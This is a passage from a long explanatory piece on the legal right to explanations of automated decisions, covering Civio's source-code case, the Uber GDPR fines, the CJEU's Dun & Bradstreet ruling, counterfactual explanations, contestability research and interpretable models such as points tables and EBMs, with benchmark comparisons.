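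Disclosing source code does create a security risk, but most of it comes from the parts of a program that log users in and query databases. A rule that compares a household's income with a legal threshold is of little use to an attacker. A government worried about security could separate its decision rules from the rest of the program and publish only the rules. Civio made a similar fallback request, which it narrowed at the July 2025 hearing to the part of the code that makes the decision, so that it could compare that code with the law. If the entire program is safe only as long as nobody outside reads it, the state has a security problem even without disclosure, because employees and contractors have read it.

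The Supreme Court ruled for Civio on 11 September 2025 and ordered access to the source code. Civio (2025) reports that the court refused to treat national security or intellectual property as absolute limits on access. According to the legal publisher Civil-Mercantil, the general principle is that when automated decisions concern social rights, citizens must get the information they need to understand how the system works. Sometimes this includes the source code, so that they can check whether the system follows the rules it is supposed to apply.

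The words "sometimes" and "social rights" leave authorities room to resist. Vink (2026) reports in *Hidden automated decisions for social services* that Civio is preparing new requests that cite the judgment and target algorithms in social security and the public employment services, among others.

### What worker representatives can ask for

Freedom-of-information law doesn't reach a private employer's software. For that, worker representatives need labour law or a collective agreement.

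Spain's Rider Law of 2021 made many delivery riders employees. It also gave works councils, the elected bodies that represent a company's staff, the right to know the "parameters, rules and instructions" behind algorithms that affect working conditions, hiring or job retention. This right applies to banks and call centres as well as delivery apps. In July 2025 Spain's National Court ordered the company Foundever to inform worker representatives about the algorithms that organise shifts and breaks.

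"Parameters" here means the factors a system takes into account, such as punctuality or customer ratings, as it usually does in labour law, rather than the numbers inside a model. An employer could list all of those factors and say how it uses them without revealing any of the model's weights.

Spanish unions have negotiated requirements beyond those in law. The national agreement for banks signed in 2021 covers personnel decisions that a digital model makes without human intervention. Banks must tell worker representatives about the data that feed the algorithm, its logic and the evaluation of its results. Just Eat's Spanish delivery company agreed with two unions that year to set up a joint committee on its algorithm. In Britain, the Trades Union Congress, a federation of unions, published a draft bill in 2024 that would give workers a personalised explanation of high-risk decisions and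 a right to human review.

None of these texts includes a demand for source code. A union bargains over what the employer will do next. If a shift system penalises people who refuse late work, the union wants to know about the penalty and change it. The code would help mainly if the union suspected that the employer's description of the system was wrong.

### Uber's drivers

The case that led to the largest penalty in this field began when French drivers could not find out why Uber had suspended them. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that a Swiss digital-rights group, PersonalData.io, helped them seek data about the decisions that affected their work. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, filed a complaint with France's data protection authority on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch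 authority took over the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists three fines that resulted from the complaint. The first, €10 million in December 2023, was for failing to inform drivers properly. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found in *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023) that Uber had, among other failings, offered drivers its guidance notes only in English. The second, €290 million in July 2024, was for sending data outside the European Union and had nothing to do with algorithms.

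The third came in August 2026 and was for €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* names two failures, both between 2018 and 2022:

- Uber made fully automated decisions about drivers, which Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits when they have serious effects. Its systems temporarily blocked accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently blocked them if the ratings stayed low.
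- Uber didn't tell drivers enough about these automated decisions, as Article 13 requires.

PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that the authority did not divide the fine between the two, and puts the total at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment. Sterling reports that Uber denies ever having automated permanent deactivations. Uber also says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. PersonalData.io is preparing a class action.

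Campaigners for open algorithms have reason to welcome the fine, although the authority didn't punish Uber for keeping a formula secret. Uber could have complied without showing anyone its code, by having a person with real authority review each case and by telling drivers clearly how the system worked.

Uber's fraud checks are also the case in which the gaming objection is most persuasive. The systems checked for drivers who took unnecessary detours to raise fares or accepted trips they didn't intend to complete. If, for example, three long detours in a week triggered a suspension and Uber published that threshold, a dishonest driver would stop at two.

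The objection is much weaker for the other systems. Knowing the income limit for the Spanish discount doesn't help anyone who earns too much, unless they can falsify their tax records. The limit is in a public decree anyway. If the lender's applicants learn that missed payments count against them and start paying on time, the lender should benefit. Secrecy is useful when people can change what the system measures without changing what the organisation cares about. Even then, an employer could show the exact thresholds to a union's expert in confidence, and tell drivers that detours count without saying how many.

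### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union adopted the Platform Work Directive in October 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers people who work through apps such as Uber's, including the self-employed.

Under Article 9, a platform must tell workers which kinds of decisions its automated systems make or support, which data and main parameters the systems consider, and the relative importance of those parameters. It must also give the grounds for decisions to block an account or refuse payment. Workers' representatives receive this information in more detail, and they receive it before the platform introduces a change that affects working conditions.

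Under Article 11, a worker can ask for an explanation of an individual decision and speak to a contact person who is competent and authorised to discuss it. If the platform restricts, suspends or closes an account, it must give written reasons by the day this takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review and must get a reasoned reply within two weeks. Article 10 requires a human to make the decision to suspend or close an account, so a permanent deactivation like those the Dutch authority described would be illegal even if the platform fully explained it.

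Article 13 may matter most to unions. When a platform consults workers' representatives about its automated systems, they can bring in an expert of their choice, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's proportionate costs. Houston's teachers had to sue in federal court to get their expert any access to the code. The directive doesn't guarantee access to code, but an expert can at least recognise evasive answers and ask better questions.

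### When the formula was learned from data

The courts dealt with systems that people could have followed if they had been given access. The Italian and Spanish programs applied rules that officials had chosen. Houston's model estimated its numbers from test results, but it combined them by adding and multiplying, and each number had a meaning.

The directive calls for the relative importance of each main parameter. Anyone can read this off the lender's two-fact formula, but in the lender's neural network it varies from one applicant to the next, so someone has to choose a method for averaging it. Different methods can give different rankings, and a platform could choose the one that makes its system look best.

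Disclosing the code would help even less than it did in the other cases. The code that runs the lender's network might be twenty lines long, and nearly the same code would run a network that predicts rainfall. The two networks differ in their weights. To find out why the weights have their particular values, an expert would also need the training data, which contain other people's financial records. The EU's Court of Justice has held that merely communicating a complex mathematical formula doesn't explain a decision. France doesn't allow its public authorities to base individual decisions solely on algorithms that revise their own rules.

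Access to the weights is still useful because an expert can run a model that nobody can read. A union with a copy of the network that rates its members could recompute every rating and catch errors in the data. It could also invent 10,000 workers, change only their age or sick-leave record, and count how many ratings fall. An employer could allow the same experiments without disclosing the weights, by letting the union's expert submit cases and see the results. The union would then need a way to confirm that the expert was testing the same version that rates its members.

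## The view that the decision, not the formula, must be explained

When a lender refuses a loan, the applicant usually wants to know which facts about them counted and what would have changed the result, and rarely wants to recompute the score. People who hold this view think the lender owes the applicant those answers and a way to contest the decision, whether or not anyone outside the lender sees the formula.

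Their best argument is that most people can't get either answer from the formula. Nobody can find the answers by reading the neural network's 5,569 parameters, but the lender can find them in seconds by running the network on slightly different data. It makes sense to put the duty on the party that can easily meet it. The duty also stays the same however complicated the model is, so a lender can't escape it by choosing a model that nobody can read.

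### A phone contract for ten euros a month

European law mostly follows this view. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in 2019.

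It had sent her little more than a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score indicated very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

An administrative court in Vienna then had to decide what the agency must still disclose, and it wanted the customer to be able to check the explanation. Its expert drew up a list that supporters of disclosure would like: her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers.

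In February 2025, the CJEU held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". Instead of adopting the list, it derived the content of that right from its purpose, which is to let people express a view on the decision and contest it. An explanation they can't understand doesn't serve that purpose. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to satisfy the right.

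Instead, the company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used. It must do this even if the calculation is complex. The judges suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell the person the extent to which different data would have changed the result. In this case, the agency also had to explain how it arrived at the bad profile that the phone company saw, if that differed from the good one it had shown the customer.

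If a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that EU law does not permit an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

The customer got less than the Vienna court wanted for her. She can check whether her data are correct, because the GDPR separately entitles her to a copy of them. But if she suspects that the explanation itself is false, she depends on a regulator or judge to examine the calculation.

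### What courts and regulators did next

Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial services. It warned that a general description of credit scoring would probably not be enough and that an explanation had to deal with the individual's own case.

Austria's Federal Administrative Court applied the ruling to a different complaint in May 2025, as PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports. A credit agency had answered a request in 2018 with three pages and denied that it made automated decisions. The proceedings showed that the agency had sent companies scores for the complainant in 2016 and 2018. The agency claimed trade secrecy but never specified what was secret and, despite repeated requests, never gave the court the material to assess. The judges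 gave the agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

A German court was more specific about what such an explanation should contain. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a woman had applied to several banks for consumer loans of about €2,500 to €3,000, and all had refused. The court ordered the credit agency to list the data behind each score and state what the score would have been without each item. It also awarded her €3,000 in damages.

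The refused applicant in the lending example earned 30,000 euros and had missed two payments. Such a letter would give the applicant's estimated chance of repayment as 0.20. It would also give the estimate with one missed payment, 0.35, and with none, 0.55, which would have been enough for approval.

The court also required the agency to group similar items that make no difference on their own. This is sensible because a model might treat two missed payments exactly like one. Removing either would then change nothing, and the letter would wrongly suggest that missed payments didn't matter. Income is harder to remove because the formula needs some number for it. The lender could substitute zero or the average income, and the answer would depend on which it chose.

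Not every claimant can get as far as the woman in Bayreuth. In July 2025 Munich's higher regional court took the position that people can't get an injunction against scoring unless they show a decision that rested substantially on the score (OLG München, *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring*, 2025).

### Where the European rights come from

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require organisations to tell people about automated decisions without waiting for a request, and Article 15 lets people ask about them. Article 22 generally bans fully automated decisions, except those that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their point of view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

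The phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71, part of the regulation's introductory text. Scholars therefore disagreed about whether a right to an explanation existed, until the CJEU interpreted Article 15 as granting one.

In December 2023, the CJEU had already ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The right therefore binds the agency in such cases. Otherwise, the agency could claim that the bank made the decision, while a bank that bought the score might not know how it was calculated.

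A September 2025 case shows how duties are divided between a credit-scoring agency and a company that uses its scores. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports that an Austrian energy supplier automatically rejected a consumer because of a score from the agency KSV1870. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, the authority accepted that the automated decision was necessary for a contract, but reprimanded the supplier for explaining the decision's logic badly. The authority barred KSV1870 from scoring the consumer for automated decisions without the consumer's agreement, because the agency had neither a contract with the consumer nor consent.

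Two newer laws also cover decisions in which a human takes part. The Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from November 2026, entitles consumers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of a credit assessment, including the logic of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, notes that automated processing need only be "involved" for this right to apply, a much lower threshold than the GDPR's.

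Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of most kinds of high-risk system. The affected person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so Górski concludes that credit applicants must rely on the directive instead. Article 86 should matter more to people whose job application or benefit claim was rejected by a human with the system's help.

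None of these texts describes what a good explanation looks like in practice. The Dutch data protection authority, which fined Uber over automated suspensions, published draft guidance on explanation in 2026.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, they must state the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The reasons must be the factors that the lender actually scored, but the official commentary doesn't require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted.

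The refused applicant might therefore receive a letter naming income and past missed payments. They would know which records to check, but not that they would still have been refused with one fewer missed payment. The kind of explanation the CJEU suggested would be more useful.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in a circular that lenders must not use a model so complex that they can't give accurate reasons for their decisions. In a second circular in 2023, it warned them not to pick the nearest item from a sample list if the real reason was something else. The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The act and the regulation still require lenders to give applicants accurate reasons, but the bureau no longer has guidance stating explicitly that complexity is no defence.

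Colorado's 2026 statute covers automated decisions beyond credit, in areas such as employment and housing. It replaces a 2024 act that never took effect. From January 2027, people who receive an adverse decision will be able to get an explanation, correct wrong data and ask for human review.

### Searching for the nearest approval

The method that best fits the CJEU's suggestion is the counterfactual explanation, which Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017. They treated it as an optimisation problem: find the smallest change to the person's data that would give the result they wanted. In symbols, the search looks for the altered data x′ that make this sum as small as possible:

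λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real data, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data, and y′ is the desired output. The squared term penalises altered data that don't produce the desired output, and d penalises altered data that are far from the real data. The number λ sets the balance between the two penalties, and the search raises it until the output is close enough to y′. A lender can run this search on any model by feeding in altered data and looking at the outputs, without interpreting the model's weights.

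The distance d has to compare euros with missed payments. Wachter and colleagues divided each change by the typical spread of that fact in the data (its median absolute deviation) and added up the results. Suppose the typical spread is 10,000 euros for income and one for missed payments. The applicant has several ways to reach approval:

- no missed payments and the same income, at a distance of 2
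- one missed payment and an income of 45,000 euros, at a distance of 1 + 1.5 = 2.5
- two missed payments and an income of 65,000 euros, at a distance of 3.5

The nearest approval is the one with no missed payments, so the letter would read, "We would have approved your application if you had missed no payments." The lender could add that an income of 65,000 euros would also have been enough. (It has to restrict the search to whole numbers of missed payments, or the search could come back with a quarter of one.)

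The ranking depends on how distance is measured. If incomes varied more among applicants, with a typical spread of 25,000 euros, the distances would be 2, 1.6 and 1.4. The nearest approval would then be the one that requires more than doubling the applicant's income, even though the model and the applicant were the same. A lender therefore has some freedom over which true explanation it gives.

### Whether an explanation can overturn a decision

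An applicant can use a counterfactual in two ways. They can accept the refusal and try to meet the condition next time, which researchers call recourse, or they can argue that the refusal was wrong. Recourse has received far more attention. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what it would take to win the argument instead. They judge decisions by the lender's own standards, such as its aim of lending to people who will repay, and distinguish four levels of error, from the strongest grounds for reversal to the weakest:

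- Normative contestability: the decision is wrong about the person. The lender refused somebody who would in fact have repaid.
- Epistemic contestability: the decision is wrong about what the person's data warrant. Among people with these data, the true chance of repayment is above the lender's threshold, yet the lender refused.
- Somewhere contestability: the model makes a wrong decision about some set of data close to the person's, which may not be the person's own.
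- Somewhere inaccuracy: the model's estimated probability is off for some nearby data, though every decision may still be right.

A counterfactual gives an applicant only "somewhere contestability", and only with help from their own intuition. Suppose the lender's network refuses somebody who earns 30,000 euros but would approve the same person at 30,200. The applicant objects that, intuitively, people this similar should get the same decision. Even if that is right, it shows only that one of the two decisions is wrong, and the mistake could be the approval at 30,200. The objection would also apply to any threshold, because every threshold separates people who are nearly alike. The lender's old formula, for example, refuses an applicant with two missed payments who earns 64,990 euros but approves one who earns 65,000.

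Feature attribution does no better in their analysis. LIME, one such method, fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs for data near the applicant's. Suppose it shows that asking for a larger loan would raise the chance of approval. That looks wrong, but it shows at most that the model is inaccurate for some data near the applicant's. Since most models are inaccurate somewhere, a lender would have little reason to reverse its decision.

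### Better evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence they consider strong enough to reverse a decision. One is predictive multiplicity, in which equally good models disagree about the person. Suppose the lender trains its network 100 times, varying only such things as the random starting numbers, and all 100 versions predict repayment about equally well. If 60 would refuse the applicant and 40 would approve, at least 40 are wrong about the applicant, whichever answer is correct. The lender had no good reason to prefer the version it used, so there was at least a 40% chance of picking a wrong one.

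An applicant would benefit from knowing this, but it is a better reason for a careful second look than for automatic approval, since most of the versions still refuse. Even when all 100 versions agree, misleading training data may have led them to the same mistake.

Wrong data about the person give stronger grounds for a challenge. If the applicant proves that the missed payments were somebody else's, and the model would approve the loan without them, the lender can uphold the refusal only by doubting its own model. To find out whether a correction would change the result, the applicant needs what the researchers call "what-if" access, the ability to run the model on a limited number of altered inputs.

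The remaining kind is overruling evidence, or relevant facts that were never part of the model's input. A student flagged for cheating by a detection program can produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. A loan applicant might show that both payments failed because of a bank's technical fault. This evidence comes closest to showing that the decision is wrong about the person, but the model has no input for it, so a human has to judge how much it changes the decision.

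The researchers argue that the GDPR already gives people some rights to all of this. Their case is strong for personal data and for overruling evidence, because people can obtain a copy of their data and state their point of view. It is weaker for predictive multiplicity. They rely partly on a passage in recital 71 about minimising errors, and a lender would have to train many extra models to comply.

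### When the nearest counterfactual is the wrong one

Freiesleben and colleagues set aside discrimination, where counterfactuals are most powerful. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine a hiring model that rejects an applicant called Kenji. The smallest change that would have reversed the decision is one more year of experience, but the model would also have accepted him if he were white. A company that reports only the smallest change will tell Kenji about experience and omit the fact that gives him grounds to demand that it revoke the decision.

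The counterfactuals that help someone contest a decision tend to involve things they can't change, such as race or age, while advice for next time has to involve things they can, so one explanation will rarely serve both purposes. Changing one characteristic at a time can also miss discrimination. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. Ruling out such combinations for ten protected characteristics would require testing 1,023 changes, even if each characteristic had only one alternative value.

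A counterfactual often has to be combined with other evidence. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. Even if a higher test score would have got him an interview, he would still have to show that his condition explained the low score and would make little difference to his work.

Huang and Grote nevertheless set a lower standard for success, counting a decision as contestable once there is a serious possibility of error. Information can be enough to trigger a review without being enough to overturn the decision. They suggest letting people submit a limited number of their own queries to the model, which is close to the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues want. This would also make it harder for a company to present only the explanation that flatters it most.

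### Justification instead of explanation

Górski thinks the whole debate relies too much on techniques that developers invented for themselves. He reports that lawyers who saw the output of explanation tools were unsure how to interpret it. He calls giving such output to consumers "regulatory fiction" because the company has formally complied but the consumer can't use the result.

He wants organisations to justify their decisions instead. Philosophers of science distinguish how somebody arrives at a conclusion from the reasons that support it, and courts do something similar. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, but nobody expects a report of which neurons fired. The judge also can't simply write that an expert witness reached this conclusion. A bank that relies on a credit score should likewise cite the facts of the application and the legal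 and contractual rules that led to refusal.

Giving applicants a justification would produce much better letters. If the bank's written policy is to refuse anybody with two missed payments in the past year, the applicant can dispute the dates or argue that the policy is unlawful. But a justification can be convincing even if it has nothing to do with the calculation. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications from the case file and the output of explanation tools, and he acknowledges that they may state falsehoods. A bank whose only policy is to follow its network could then send every applicant a plausible reason that played no part in the refusal. The CJEU requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied", so a justification can add to an explanation of the decision but can't replace it.

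### How defenders of the right can answer

Defenders of the right can accept most of this criticism. They don't need a counterfactual to prove that a decision was wrong, because Article 22 lets the person ask for a review by a human, who can consider other evidence. The explanation therefore only has to show the person what to dispute. An applicant who reads that two missed payments led to the refusal knows which entry in their file to check and can judge whether checking it is worthwhile.

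The criticism also applies to counterfactuals used alone, which the CJEU offered as only one possible form of explanation. A lender could send applicants a copy of their data, the score they would have received without each item, and several counterfactuals, then let them test a few more. Lenders may object that people could use these tests to copy or game the model. Limiting the number of tests would reduce that risk but would also leave some forms of discrimination undetected.

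Errors in the program itself are harder to deal with. If the lender's software counts every missed payment twice, the lender can truthfully tell an applicant with one missed payment and an income of 50,000 euros that the system would have approved them at 65,000. The correct figure is 45,000, so the applicant should have been approved, but the letter doesn't show this, and more queries to the faulty program would only confirm the wrong figure. The applicant could spot the mistake if the lender had published its lending rule, as Spain did for its electricity discount. Otherwise, somebody with access to the program has to look for it.

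## The view that only readable models should decide

Faults like the double-counted missed payment are easier to find when anyone can read the whole formula. Some researchers conclude that organisations should use only readable models, which serve as their own explanations, for decisions that can seriously harm somebody.

The best-known argument for letting only readable models decide comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) begins by arguing that an explanation that matched a model completely would be the model, so nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and the person reading it can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

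An explanation that predicts a model's outputs well may still misdescribe how the model calculates them. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history correlate with race, so a formula that includes race can imitate a model that doesn't. The scores could still be unjust, but if COMPAS doesn't use race, removing race from the model can't fix them.

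COMPAS also needs more than 130 answers about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one error. The score doesn't account for how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it is left out. In a readable model, they could see the omission at once.

The claim that explanations must be wrong holds only for explanations that stand in for the whole model. A counterfactual from the lender's network can be correct even though it leaves out almost everything else about the network. The better argument for readable models is that they give a complete account, and nobody should settle for a partial one if a readable model is just as accurate.

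Rudin's proposed rule rests on the same assumption. It would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder version would only require organisations to report how well readable models do on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin's group, repeats a stricter version that would require organisations to prove that no readable model comes close to the black box's accuracy. That is hard to prove about models nobody has built yet, so this version would amount to a ban on black boxes in many fields.

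### Points tables

The lender's formula is easy to turn into a points table. An applicant gets one point for every 5,000 euros of income, loses four for each missed payment, and needs five for approval. An applicant with an income of 30,000 euros and two missed payments scores 6 − 8 = −2.

People have drawn up such tables by hand for about a century. One from 1928 predicted parole violations and counted being a "recent immigrant" against prisoners, so a readable model can be openly prejudiced. The modern approach has a computer choose the points from data, by finding the whole numbers b₁, b₂, … between −10 and 10 that make this sum as small as possible:

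(1/n) × Σ log(1 + e^(−y × s)) + λ × (number of points that are not zero)

Here n is the number of past cases, and Σ sums over them. For each case, s is the total score, and y is 1 if the event happened and −1 if it didn't. The first part is small when the people with high totals are the ones the event happened to. The second part adds λ for every fact in the table, so a fact is included only if it reduces the first part by more than λ.

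Insisting on whole numbers makes the problem hard. With 20 facts there are 21^20 possible tables, a number with 27 digits. Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression is quick but tends to give a less accurate table. RiskSLIM, an algorithm that Rudin developed with Berk Ustun, rules out large groups of tables at once by showing that none of them can beat the best one found so far. It can solve problems with a moderate number of facts in minutes. One of its tables predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years:

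- two or more prior arrests: 1 point
- five or more prior arrests: 1 more point
- a prior arrest under a local ordinance: 1 point
- aged 18 to 24 at release: 1 point
- aged 40 or over at release: −1 point

A total of 0 means a risk of 27%, 1 means 50%, and 2 means 73%. These risks come from the same squeezing step the lender uses, with z equal to the total minus 1.

### Small trees and additive models

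A decision tree asks a series of questions and gives its answer at the end of a branch, or "leaf". CART, the classic algorithm from 1984, picks one question at a time and never checks whether a different start would have led to a better tree. Newer algorithms search for the tree with the lowest value of

(share of past cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of leaves)

If λ is 0.01, a tree with five leaves and 20% errors scores 0.25. It beats a tree with twelve leaves and 15% errors, which scores 0.27.

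Rule lists work the same way. An algorithm called CORELS needed less than a minute to find the best short rule list for arrest data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that the list's error rates are similar to those of COMPAS. Anyone can see that the list predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record but not for a woman of the same age and record, and can object to that.

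Additive models are more flexible. Their general form is

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d)

where E[y] is the expected outcome, b is a constant, and each f is a curve that turns one fact into a contribution. For a yes-or-no outcome, g usually undoes the squeezing step, so the contributions add up to z. The lender's formula is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. An additive model could instead let income count heavily up to 40,000 euros and hardly at all above that, and the lender could print the curve. Age is a good example of why this matters. The risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off, which a straight line can't represent.

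The version researchers test most often is the explainable boosting machine (EBM). It builds its curves by cycling through the facts repeatedly, making a small correction to one curve at a time. It usually also includes terms for some pairs of facts, such as age and income, which people can read as heat maps.

### Why a simple model might be as good

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same dataset with nearly the same error. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small margin of the best model's.

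Breiman also believed that accurate models generally have to be complex. Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman's own discovery undermines this. Many outcomes are partly random. For example, whether someone repays a loan may depend on losing a job next year, which can't be known from the application. Complex models tend to overfit this noise, so analysts have to use simpler ones, many of which perform about equally well. Simple functions can also approximate complicated ones, so if the set of good models is large enough, some of the complicated models in it will have simple approximations that perform nearly as well.

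Credit scoring offers some support for this view. Bruce Hoadley of Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, told Breiman that all of his own models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed the same on test data. His scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. In a 2018 competition on FICO data, entrants were supposed to build a black box and then explain it, but readable models were just as accurate.

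The argument gives a reason to expect a good simple model but doesn't guarantee one. Its premise, that simple functions can come close enough to the complicated ones, has to be tested on each problem. The Rashomon effect also creates a problem for readable models. An applicant who can read the points table a lender used to refuse them still can't tell from it why the lender chose that table over an equally accurate one. Rudin sees this choice between models as an opportunity, since algorithms can now list all the good small trees for a dataset and experts can pick one that makes sense to them.

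### What the benchmarks show

On tables of data, the usual alternatives to readable models are boosted trees, which add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A more recent alternative is the tabular foundation model, a neural network already trained on many other tables that can make predictions for a new table without further training.

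Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, examined 1,053 datasets from earlier research and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks. They rank models by Elo rating, as in chess. A lead of 400 points means that a model should win on about ten datasets for every one it loses. *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report from November, gives these ratings:

| Model | All 51 datasets | 38 classification | 13 regression |
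|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 |
| EBM (additive model) | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |

Linear models, the simplest kind of readable model, scored 988 overall, far below additive models. The EBM should still lose to LightGBM on about 71% of datasets and to Kumo-Tabular on about 98%. It comes closer to LightGBM in classification (such as approving or refusing a loan) than in regression (such as setting a credit limit).

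Elo scores reflect how often a method wins, not by how much. On average, the best method for each dataset had 21% less error than the EBM and 17% less than LightGBM. If a model ranks 90% of pairs of people in the right order, cutting its error by a fifth raises that to 92%. Whether this improvement justifies giving up a readable formula depends on the decision.

Other comparisons fit this pattern. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested a model built only from one-dimensional curves, which can change with an applicant's other characteristics. It matched or beat XGBoost, another boosted-tree method, on six of ten classification datasets but only three of fourteen regression datasets. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) included no readable model, but its foundation model averaged 0.854 on 49 classification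 datasets, against 0.828 for XGBoost.

On some problems, readable models are about as accurate as opaque ones. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on how well they identified people who had had a heart attack, using health survey answers from 442,067 Americans. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person who had a heart attack than to a random person who hadn't. The EBM and XGBoost both had an AUROC of 0.843, the best foundation model 0.844, and plain logistic regression 0.8405. Removing two facts that people usually learn only after heart disease is suspected, such as an earlier diagnosis of it, lowered every model's AUROC by about 0.05, so the choice of data mattered far more than the choice of model.

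The same experiment tested a practical benefit of readability. At a single threshold, the EBM detected 89% of men's heart attacks but only 75% of women's. Deleting the terms that involved sex reduced the average gap from 13 percentage points to 4 but did not eliminate it, because other facts still accounted for much of the difference. Also adjusting the starting value for each sex reduced the gap to about 1 point. Setting separate thresholds for men and women worked just as well, even for XGBoost. Readability helped the researchers see where the gap came from, but they could have closed it without a readable model.

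Additive models may also cope better with unfamiliar data. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built one that ranked 11th of 29 models in regression and 7th of 32 in classification on 300 datasets. They then removed whole regions of data from training and tested on those regions. Their model lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of the 22 datasets in the final comparison. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because they had excluded 18 other datasets, mostly because both models failed on them.

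Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks had not made progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". The foundation models' lead makes that claim hard to defend for tabular data in general. Rudin's better reply is that benchmarks hold the data fixed. While predicting manhole fires in New York, Rudin's team found that algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Showing power engineers a model they could read helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions more than switching algorithms did.

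This changes the effect of Rudin's rule. In 2018 it might have ruled out most black boxes for tabular data, because readable models often matched their accuracy. Now an organisation could often claim an exemption by showing that a foundation model has a lower error. A regulator would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a readable formula. Bin Tareaf and colleagues fixed a margin of 0.005 AUROC before their comparison, and a law could also set one in advance, suited to the harm at stake.

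### Images, text and sound

A column such as "missed payments" means something on its own, but one pixel of an X-ray doesn't, and neither does one of the thousands of measurements in a second of recorded speech. A short formula over such inputs would be useless. Rudin also notes that object recognition is not noisy in the same sense. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so the Rashomon argument gives less reason to expect a simple model.

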